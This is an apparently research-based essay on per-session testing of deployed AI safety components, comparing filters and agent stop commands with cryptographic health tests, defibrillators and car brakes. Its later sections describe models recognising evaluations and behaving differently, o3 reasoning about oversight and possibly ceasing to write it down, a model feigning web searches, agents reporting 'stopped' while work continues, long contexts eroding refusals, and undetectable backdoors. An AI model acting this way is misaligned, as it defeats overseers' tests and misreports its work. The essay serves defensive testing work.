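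The test uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the trusted source and 50 from the relay, then compares the two sets with a chi-squared test, which gives a p-value for each prompt. To combine the p-values, the tester averages tan(π(1/2 − p)) over the prompts and converts the average T to a single p-value, 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the total, while a very small one adds a large number. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005, which remains small even though four of the five prompts were uninformative.

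Miao and colleagues tested all 240 cases in which one of 16 models posed as another. Even for the hardest pair to tell apart, the average combined p-value was below 0.005. For four models they studied more closely, the test was right over 99.5% of the time on average. Honest services count for only a sixteenth of that average, so it could still be above 99.5% if the test wrongly flagged 7% of them. Auditing one of these four models takes 250 requests and costs $0.003 to $0.048, plus $0.06 to $0.96 for reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

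The test can also fail the right model when its settings change. When Miao and colleagues added instructions such as a required answer format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under the mildest changes, such as a neutral system prompt. These failures are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know which model is running, but they may be useful to one who wants to rely on an earlier evaluation, since an added system prompt can also change how a model handles harmful requests.

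A relay might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Miao and colleagues estimate the share by finding which mixture of the two models' answers best fits the relay's replies. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was six percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and three with 200. The simulations assumed that each request had the same independent chance of substitution, but a relay could instead recognise the five prompts and always send them to the real model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts private and changing them periodically. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while those to the private ones change, the provider may have adapted to the public test.

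### The Claude bugs of August 2025

Partial faults also occur by accident, and they can be hard to find even for the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded replies from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

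The table shows how many test requests are needed for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, if each request is routed independently.

| Service and time | Share of requests misrouted | Test requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 |

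However, Anthropic describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If a tester had sent all 18 requests in one conversation, they might all have gone to the same server, and the chance of finding the fault would have been close to 16% instead of 95%. Three conversations of six requests each would have given about 41%. To reach 95%, the tester would have needed 18 separately routed requests. Anthropic does not say what tied a follow-up to its server, so a cautious tester would vary the account and the connection as well as the conversation.

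Sticky routing helps someone who tests the model just before using it. Test requests at the start of a session will probably go to the same server as the real requests that follow, so they are good evidence about that session but little evidence about the service as a whole. This works only if the test and real requests share whatever ties requests to a server.

A tester could also reach a wrong server without noticing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If only a quarter of the misrouted replies had looked wrong, the tester would have needed 74 independent requests in the worst hour instead of 18.

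A border input might not have helped much either. Suppose the component normally gives two answers to it equally often, and the wrong servers always give the first. With 16% of requests misrouted, the first answer's share rises only from 50% to 58%. Detecting that rise 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 300 independent replies. If the wrong servers gave a new answer instead, seeing it once could be enough.

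The other two bugs depended even more on circumstances. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It sometimes made the software discard the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. The bug also depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next. A change test during a quiet hour might never have produced the batch size that triggered it.

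Anthropic has since added a pre-release check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers customers use, where routing errors can show up.

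## Testing the demanded function itself in each session

If an engineer sets a harm filter to record harmful messages instead of blocking them, change tests on the model will still pass, because the model has not changed. To find this fault in a per-session test, the operator has to send a message that the filter should block and see whether it gets through.

The right test demand depends on the function. A filter can be tested with a message known to contain harmful content. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can be given a stop command during a harmless task. An emergency brake can be tested with a foam target in the car's path. The tester judges the final action by checking whether the message arrived, the work stopped or the car slowed down.

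### From the input to the final action

Testing a message filter's model alone covers only one of the steps needed to block a message. An app sends the message to the filter, which may shorten or reformat it. The model then reads the result and writes a verdict, other software interprets the verdict, and another program blocks the message.

The table compares that test with two wider ones. A dry run sends the message by the normal route but stops once the filter has recorded its decision. A full test continues until the filter has blocked the message or let it through.

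| Fault | Model alone | Dry run | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights make the model miss most hazards | found | found | found |
| An app sends messages around the filter | missed | found | found |
| The filter cuts off the harmful part of a long message | missed | found | found |
| Software misreads the model's verdict | missed | found | found |
| The filter records its verdict but doesn't block | missed | missed | found |
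| The filter times out when the server is busy | missed | found only under load | found only under load |

Even the full test finds these faults only if the test demand takes the affected route. If customers can reach a model through a website or a phone app, testing through the website cannot show that the app skips the filter, and testing with a short message cannot show that the filter cuts off long ones.

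An operator might test an agent's stop command by asking the agent to copy one dummy file per second, then sending the command after 20 files. The test passes if no new file appears more than five seconds after the command. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because the agent may write "stopped" while a program it started keeps copying. The operator should also try the command during a long step, since some systems may not read new commands until the current step ends.

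To test an automatic emergency brake, an engineer could feed recorded pictures of a pedestrian into its recognition software. That would not test the lens, which may be dirty, or the brakes, which may be worn. Driving the car toward a foam target on a test track tests both, although braking gently from low speed may not reveal a fault that appears only in hard braking.

Plant operators accept a similar gap when they test a shutdown valve by moving it only part of the way, as in the HSE example. A dry run of a filter is also a partial test, and it can be useful if the operator also runs a full test less often. Suppose a filter develops one dangerous fault a year and the dry run finds 80% of such faults. The coverage formula gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.009 for a daily dry run with a monthly full test, compared with 0.042 for the monthly test alone.

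### Self-tests in cryptographic equipment

Cryptographic equipment needs self-tests for two different kinds of component. One is the encryption algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same key and message. The device can therefore test it by encrypting a stored message and comparing the result with a stored answer. The algorithm fails this known-answer test if even one bit of the result is wrong.

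FIPS 140-3, the US security standard for such equipment, also specifies when self-tests run. According to atsec (2020), a security company, a device must check at start-up that its software is intact. If it can let data through unencrypted, it must also test that bypass function. The standard moved most algorithm tests from start-up to just before the algorithm's first use.

An entropy source turns physical noise into random bits for secret keys. Its correct output is unpredictable, so a known-answer test can't check it. Kelsey explains in *Health tests in 90B* that the source's failures stay hidden because messages still encrypt and decrypt normally and later processing makes poor output look random. An attacker may nevertheless be able to guess the keys.

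The US standards institute NIST sets out tests for this case in its document SP 800-90B. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, require three kinds:

- Start-up tests examine at least 1,024 consecutive samples before the source's first use. The device may not release those samples until the tests pass. NIST had asked for 4,096 samples in its draft.
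- Continuous tests examine every sample while the source runs. They don't delay the output, so some bad samples may leave the device before an alarm.
- On-demand tests let the operator repeat at least the start-up tests at any time, if necessary by restarting the device.

The standard's tests check for changes in how often values occur. They are based on the source's min-entropy H, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most common value. If that value appears a quarter of the time, H is 2 bits per sample.

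The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row, where

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂α / H⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 2^−20, about one in a million, and H is 2, then C is 1 + 20/2, or 11. A source stuck on one value therefore fails after 11 samples.

The test is much slower to detect a partial loss of randomness. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a source with 8 bits of entropy per sample and a false alarm rate of about one in 10^12, for which C is 6. If a fault halves the entropy, so that each sample has a 1/16 chance of repeating the one before, the test takes about a million samples to raise an alarm. Accepting a false alarm rate of one in a million would lower C to 4 and the average wait to about 4,400 samples.

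The adaptive proportion test is meant for such cases. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value appears in a window of 1,024 samples, or 512 if the source has more than two possible values. For a source that should produce 0 and 1 equally often, the expected count is about 512, and the test raises an alarm at 589. If a fault makes 1 appear 60% of the time, this test raises an alarm after about 1,800 samples on average, while the repetition count test takes about 114,000.

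The German rules for random number generators also treat total failure and smaller defects separately. *Tailored Health Tests for Physical Entropy Sources* (Kelsey and Mittmann, 2023) reports that the rules require an immediate reaction to a total failure, whereas the test for smaller defects only has to react "sufficiently soon". Tests of a harm filter can be divided the same way. If the filter normally misses 2% of hazards, it should miss four in a row by chance in only about one of every six million sets of four test demands. A test that raises an alarm after four misses in a row would therefore detect a disabled filter after four demands, with very few false alarms. But if the filter still caught half of all hazards, ten demands would trigger the alarm only 25% of the time.

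### What to measure and where to set the alarm

Kelsey and Mittmann show that the choice of measurement can greatly affect how many samples a test needs. In their example, a detector counts particles from a radioactive source in short intervals, and the output bit is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. A healthy source gives an average count of at least 2.84, and the security claim requires 2.14. If the average falls from 2.84 to 2.14, the share of odd counts changes only from 49.8% to 49.3%. Testing the average count takes 128 to 2,048 samples, depending on the error rates the designer will accept. Testing the output bits takes 2,048 times as many for comparable error rates.

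Many classifiers also compute a score before giving a verdict. Suppose the scores for harmful messages follow a bell curve, and the filter blocks everything above a threshold that 98% of them exceed. If the whole curve shifts until only 90% exceed it, a test of the average score over ten harmful messages detects the change about 24% of the time. Counting misses among the same ten messages, with about the same false alarm rate, detects it only 7% of the time. The operator still needs to check the final action, because the scores would look normal even if the blocking program had failed.

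A backup can also hide a failure. Suppose two filters each independently catch 98% of hazards, so that together they catch 99.96%. If one stops working, the pair still catches 98%, and ten test demands will rarely reveal the change. To avoid a similar problem, SP 800-90B requires tests on the noise source before any later processing. An operator should test each filter separately, as well as the whole path.

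The alarm level is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. Kelsey and Mittmann recommend claiming less than the component normally delivers and setting the alarm between the two levels. In the particle example, the alarm goes off when the average count falls below 2.49, about halfway between the average for a healthy source and the average the claim requires.

Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, warns that the standard's formulas make the tests weak for most designs. The formulas assume independent samples, which most sources do not produce, and designers often enter a cautious entropy estimate, well below what the output appears to have. False alarms and real detections then both become much rarer than intended. Hill recommends setting the cutoffs from the source's measured behaviour, which NIST allows if the designer justifies it.

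The same mistake is easy to make with a classifier. Suppose it catches 98% of hazards, but the operator cautiously claims only 90%. To keep the false alarm rate near 0.2% at the claimed level, the operator must set the alarm to sound at five misses in ten. If the catch rate then fell to 50%, the alarm would detect the fall only 62% of the time, compared with 95% for an alarm set at three misses.

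Conditions during the evaluation also matter. In April 2026, NIST began strongly recommending that laboratories evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and it will require this after the end of 2026 (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*). For a hosted model, the equivalent would be measuring the normal miss rate at busy and quiet hours before choosing an alarm level.

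### Ten test demands

Consider a classifier that catches 98% of hazards when it is sound. At the start of each session, the operator sends ten hazards and raises an alarm if the classifier misses at least three. If q is the probability of a miss and the results are independent, the probability of an alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9 − 45q²(1 − q)^8.

The three subtracted terms are the probabilities of no misses, one miss and two misses. For the sound classifier, they are 81.7%, 16.7% and 1.5%, which leaves a false alarm rate of 0.09%. With one session a day, that is about one false alarm every three years.

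The table compares this rule with several others.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Detects a fall to 90% | Detects a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 miss in 10 | 18% | 65% | 99.9% |
| At least 2 misses in 10 | 1.6% | 26% | 99% |
| At least 3 misses in 10 | 0.09% | 7% | 95% |
| At least 3 misses in 10, with a retest after exactly 2 | 0.18% | 19% | 99% |
| At least 11 misses in 170, over 17 sessions | 0.07% | 96% | over 99.9% |

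With an alarm set at three misses, the test will almost always detect a disabled filter and usually detect a badly damaged one, but it is poor at detecting a mild decline. Under the zero-failure bound, even ten catches out of ten would support only the claim that the classifier misses fewer than 26% of hazards.

Lowering the alarm level to one miss would help, but a sound classifier would then fail nearly one session in five. Staff may start to ignore alarms that are usually false, and every unnecessary shutdown is disruptive.

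### Using more evidence when it is needed

The retest in the table reduces this conflict. If the classifier misses exactly two of the first ten hazards, the operator sends 20 more and raises an alarm if the classifier misses at least two of those. This raises the chance of detecting a fall to 90% from 7% to 19%. A sound classifier needs the retest in only 1.5% of sessions, so the average number of test demands rises from 10 to 10.3. Kelsey and Mittmann similarly suggest stopping an entropy source's output and running more tests before shutting it down. They also suggest counting failures among the last 64 tests and shutting the source down if there are too many.

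Pooling results across sessions gives the operator a much larger sample without extra testing. Ten demands per session over 17 sessions make 170, and an alarm at 11 misses detects a fall to 90% about 96% of the time. If the operator instead judged each session separately, with an alarm at three misses, the chance of detecting the same fall at least once in those 17 sessions would be 71%. The chance of at least one false alarm from a sound classifier would be 1.5%, about 20 times as high as with pooling.

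With pooling, the classifier may remain in use for more than two weeks before there is enough evidence, so the operator should keep the single-session alarm for serious failures. Checking a moving total every day would shorten the wait, but it would also give a sound classifier more chances to fail the test, so the alarm level would have to rise.

With a sequential test, the operator doesn't have to choose the number of demands in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The operator specifies a normal miss rate, here 2%, and an unacceptable one, here 10%, and starts a running score at 1. A miss is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so each miss multiplies the score by 5. Each catch multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so about 19 catches cancel one miss.

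To keep false alarms to about 0.1% and missed declines to about 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 950 and declares a pass when it falls to 0.05. A disabled filter triggers the alarm after five demands, while a classifier that catches everything passes after 36. On average, the test needs about 60 demands for a sound classifier and a little over 80 for one that has fallen to 90%. The fixed test with similar error rates always needs 170.

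The operator can carry the score from one session to the next but must reset it to 1 after a pass. Otherwise, a long record of earlier catches could cancel out the misses from a new fault.

These figures assume that the results are independent. If a slow server causes several misses at once, the false alarm rate will be higher than the table shows. Such an alarm may still be useful, since real hazards sent at that moment would probably be missed too.

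### Choosing the inputs

The simplest test would send the same ten hazards every day. Antivirus programs have a similar test, a harmless 68-character file called EICAR that their makers have agreed to treat as a virus. If the program flags the file, it is switched on and scanning. But it may recognise only that exact file, so the result is no evidence that it can recognise real viruses.

Fixed test messages for a harm filter can become useless in a similar way. An engineer may add them to a list of blocked phrases, they may end up in the training data, or the server may store its earlier verdicts and return them without running the model. The operator can avoid this by drawing new messages for each session from a large pool that nobody uses for training. (A model might still recognise new messages as artificial, which is a separate problem.)

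One advantage of a fixed set is that the operator knows how the evaluated version responded to it. Suppose the classifier caught all ten messages during the evaluation and always gives the same answer to the same message. Any miss then shows that something has changed. If a fault lowers the catch rate from 98% to 90% by affecting messages at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the ten will now get through. If all ten are still caught, the test will keep passing every day despite the fault.

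The operator can get both advantages by recording the evaluated version's answer to every message in the pool and drawing new messages only from those it caught. The chance of detecting the fall is then 57% in each session and about 99% after five. This is far better than the 7% in the table because none of the misses come from blind spots the evaluation had already found. If answers vary from run to run, some misses will still occur by chance. If that chance is 0.2% per message, about 2% of sessions would include such a miss, and the operator could repeat the message several times before deciding.

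A pre-deployment test of 2,995 demands would supply ten messages a day, without repeats, for about ten months. The pool also needs regular additions, because people change how they phrase harmful requests. Each added message must be run on the evaluated version before it can join this comparison, so someone must still have a copy of that version.

### When several answers are acceptable

A filter's output is either right or wrong, but a model that writes free text can respond well in several ways. A model asked for help with a poison might refuse, explain the dangers or suggest a doctor. A test that compared its reply with one stored answer would raise a false alarm whenever the wording changed.

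The tester should instead define what the final result must or must not contain. For the poison request, a reply might fail if it includes a usable recipe or dose, and pass otherwise. The agent with the dummy files passes if it stops copying in time, however it acknowledges the stop command. Some conditions need more than one part. For example, a chatbot that should transfer suicidal users to a human fails if it replies kindly but never makes the transfer.

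The normal pass rate should come from the evaluated version, with the same judge and rules as the daily test. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies, the normal rate will then include that error. An inaccurate estimate of the rate can greatly change the number of false alarms. For example, if a classifier is estimated to catch 98% of hazards but really catches 96%, an alarm that triggers at three misses in ten will go off in 0.6% of sessions instead of 0.09%.

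### Defibrillators

Automated external defibrillators, the devices in public places that can restart a heart with an electric shock, may wait years for their first use and test themselves regularly in the meantime. *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures* (DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues, 2012) covers reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1993 to 2008 in which the patient had died. These reports included 1,150 failed attempts to use a defibrillator. In 524 of these attempts, the device recommended a shock but did not deliver it. In another 252 it did not finish analysing the heart rhythm, and in 37 it never switched on.

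DeLuca and colleagues found that some devices switched off unexpectedly because of conditions that the self-test had missed. Battery and power problems caused 23.2% of the failures, and pads and connectors caused 23.7%, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Study*. These figures don't give a failure rate, since the reports leave out successful uses. They are also uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed on the most likely cause in only 56% of cases.

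Later cases show specific gaps in the self-tests. Courthouse News reported 64 complaints about four resistors in Powerheart and CardioVive defibrillators. The self-test might not detect a failure of these resistors, and in two of the cases the device failed to deliver a shock. The FDA warned users about malfunctions in these brands, which affected about 300,000 devices worldwide, according to The Big Red Guide. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Powerheart, CardioVive, Nihon Kohden and/or Responder AED* (2010) records that the maker began a recall in October 2009.

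Philips found that a resistor in its HeartStart defibrillators could fail when the device applied a high voltage. Evertiq (2013) reported that a warning about the fault covered about 605,000 devices, of which owners had returned 61, or about one in 10,000. The true share of faulty devices may be higher, because most defibrillators are rarely used. Like a partial valve test, a self-test at a lower voltage would leave out the conditions in which the part fails.

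An intermittent fault may also be absent during the test. Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026) warns that an internal part of some defibrillators may develop an intermittent fault that leaves the device unable to work. The notice gives no detection rate for the self-test, but a device could in principle pass and then fail later the same day.

A self-test that finds a fault is useless if nobody sees the result. In 2025, ZOLL told owners of 1,312 Powerheart G5 defibrillators that long exposure to extreme temperatures or humidity could make the devices fail their self-tests. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ZOLL Powerheart G5* (2025) lists the required actions, including routine checks of the self-test results and a programme for monitoring the devices. The operator of a harm filter similarly needs someone to receive the alarm, or software that stops the session when the test fails.

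### Cars, airports and AI services

A garage can quickly check a car's driver-assistance system by reading the fault codes stored in its electronics, but this finds only faults that the car has already detected. A camera that points slightly too high after a windscreen replacement may leave no code. Driving towards a foam target, as safety organisations do when they rate new models, tests everything from the camera to the brakes, but it takes space and time that an ordinary garage may not have.

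Airports test their baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds an artificial image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine displays a message that the weapon was artificial and records a success. Because the images appear during ordinary work, the method can measure performance throughout a shift instead of only at its start. It doesn't test the X-ray source or detector, which requires sending a real object through the machine in a real bag.

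An AI company could mix artificial hazards into live traffic in much the same way. The closest AI case discussed so far is Anthropic's plan to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. Evaluations of ordinary answers would probably not reveal a disabled harm filter, because the model would still answer harmless questions as well as before. The company would also have to send harmful test messages through the same route as customers' messages and check that the filter blocked them.

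## Why a passed test may not predict the real demand

When a filter catches ten test messages at the start of a session, the operator assumes it would also catch a real harmful message later. More test messages of the same kind measure the catch rate more precisely, but they can't show whether that rate applies to real harmful messages. The session may have changed the filter's behaviour by then, or the filter may treat anything that looks like a test differently. It may also have a fault that appears only under a rare condition, or somebody may have tuned it to pass the test.

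### Long sessions

A language model's only record of a session is usually its context, the text it has received and produced so far. Any message or tool result in it can affect the next answer. The context may grow from a few hundred tokens at the start of a session to more than 100,000 after a day's work with software tools.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured how input length alone changes a model's behaviour. They gave four models multi-step tasks with simulated tools, some harmful and some harmless, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or about 40% according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

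A test at the start of the session would have misled an operator about both models that changed. Grok 4 Fast would have passed and then carried out harmful requests it had refused earlier, provided it could still do the work. GPT-4.1-nano seems to have become safer, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. An operator who counts refusals should therefore also send a few harmless requests to see whether the model still works.

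The padding was artificial, so these figures may not apply to real sessions, where most of the text is coherent and comes before the new demand. Both conditions did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano than random tokens placed after the task. But real sessions also contain tool errors and users who keep pressing for an answer, which padding does not imitate. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes describing refusal as something that shifts during a conversation, but it does not explain what causes the shifts.

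The operator can keep tests out of the real session by running them on a copy. Software copies the conversation so far, adds a test demand to the copy, checks the response and deletes the copy. If the component is an agent, the copy also needs its own files and tools, or the test might delete something real. If the operator tests every 20,000 tokens in a session of 200,000, the model reads 1.1 million tokens for the tests, over five times the length of the session, unless the server can reuse stored calculations.

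The copy must also match the real surroundings closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used copies of past conversations to predict how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2.

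Having GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations showed that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Tools are the hardest part to copy because their outputs depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in coding sessions, then asked another model which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was real. It initially mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network services.

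### When the model recognises the test

A test demand may stand out even in a perfect copy of the session, for example if a request for a poison recipe appears in the middle of work on a tax return. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. This ability makes a test misleading only if the model also acts differently when it recognises the test.

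Suppose a model recognises a share r of test demands, fails those at a rate f_t, and fails all other demands at a rate f_d. The test then measures a failure rate of

r f_t + (1 − r) f_d,

which is too low by r(f_d − f_t). If the model recognises 90% of tests and fails 1% of those but 5% of real demands, the test shows 1.4% instead of 5%, however many demands the operator sends. If f_t and f_d are equal, recognition does no harm, even when r is 100%.

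There is good evidence that r can be high. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans and 0.5 for guessing (cited in Devbunova, 2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*). Small open models do less well. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found that 24 of 37 did better than chance and the best reached 0.714 (2026, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*).

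Williams and colleagues got a much stronger result when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole sessions. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

Those experiments asked the model directly, but models also mention testing unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, described a training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya, reports that during this run, before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run contained no such tests,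 so the model did not learn this from practising on them.

In 2026, AI companies described similar behaviour in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. It also calls Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness significant and adds that the model does not always put this awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's safety because the model mentioned being tested so often.

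### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence on whether f_t and f_d differ is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as real or hypothetical. The model firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. They also tested four kinds of framing on harmful requests with 35 models. In 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing, the framing significantly changed how often the model complied.

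These results do not fit well with the simple theory that models behave better when they think they are being watched. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The prompts also described the situation explicitly, which may not have the same effect as clues the model picks up by itself.

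Researchers can test more directly whether awareness of a test affects a model's behavior by changing the values the model computes internally. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used this method to make several models more or less aware of a test, and found significant effects on safety that differed between models (*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*). When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

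Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case real misuse would raise the same suspicion. Only the first explanation would mean that the original test result was too favourable.

During OpenAI's training run, reasoning about oversight and rewards became more common, but misbehaviour stayed about as frequent or increased in many of the tests. In the released o3, however, remarks that a task looked like a test affected how often the model misbehaved. It seems safest to measure f_d − f_t separately for each model and function, since the published results don't support assuming any single value, including zero.

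### Making tests harder to recognise

Building tests from past use removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. In the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types where the two methods could be compared, the simulations were right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

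Past use contains few examples of rare demands. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still prefers traditional tests for rare but severe risks. As a compromise, the operator of a harm filter could collect real harmful messages from past sessions and insert each into a copy of a session on a similar subject, so that at least the message's wording comes from a real user.

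Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests using public collections of chats instead. When Williams and colleagues used one from 2023–2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Someone with access to the weights can also look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, where the prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described a test or real use. They subtracted the model's internal values for the test prompt from those for the real-use prompt, then averaged the differences to get a direction from "test" to "real". A new prompt's score is its position along that direction. Probes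 built this way separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models studied, at the best layer of each.

At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the reply would mention one. A reply that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise it. Training can also remove such remarks without removing the reasoning behind them. In one test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of runs late in training to 2.7% at release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model had become better behaved for the right reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

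Probes can also mislead. Devbunova trained one to tell tests from real use in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests, so it had mostly learned to detect the format. The error fell to 7.2% when the training data included both tests and real requests in both formats. She studied only one 8-billion-parameter model, but anyone who uses a probe should repeat this check before trusting it.

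If a model can recognise test messages as tests, this does less harm in a per-session test that checks only for changes. If the evaluated version recognised the same messages, its catch rate was inflated by the same amount, so a later fall still shows that something has gone wrong. But the test will miss a fault that affects only demands the model takes to be real.

### Faults with a hidden trigger

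Some faults appear only when the input meets a particular condition. If someone planted the fault on purpose, ordinary testing may never find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering a few digits in the amount requested.

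The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer takes a normal classifier and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. The classifier gives the answer the key holder wants if it does, and its normal answer otherwise.

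To find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the normal one, a tester would have to forge a digital signature. Even if forging it only required guessing 128 bits, a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success. Seeing some inputs that trigger the difference doesn't help the tester make new ones.

This result assumes a secure signature scheme, a dishonest trainer, and a tester who has limited computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. A tester who can read the weights might notice the added part. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger version, in which even someone with the weights and training data cannot feasibly detect the fault, but only for two simple kinds of model and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve. Neither result shows that anyone has hidden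 such a fault in a large language model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) sets a limit on a more common method, in which the attacker only adds mislabelled examples to the training data. If the model can learn the trigger condition from those examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure. This is some help after an incident, but a tester who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples to learn from.

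We can infer little about accidental faults from either proof. Nobody chose the conditions that trigger these faults to defeat a tester, so varied test inputs can find them by chance. A test of 2,995 random demands will probably include a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 demands, but has only a 0.3% chance of including one that occurs once in a million. An accidental trigger may also lie outside the input, as with one of the Claude bugs, which was set off by timing and server conditions.

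A rare accidental trigger remains rare in use. But whoever holds the key to a planted fault can trigger it at any time, so neither b nor the zero-failure bound is a guide to the risk.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider defences that don't require finding the fault. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature-based fault they built can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can stop a small trigger from working if the defender knows how large the trigger can be, but too much noise also makes the normal answers worse. The trainer could also prove that it followed the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers, but this would take far more computation than the training itself.

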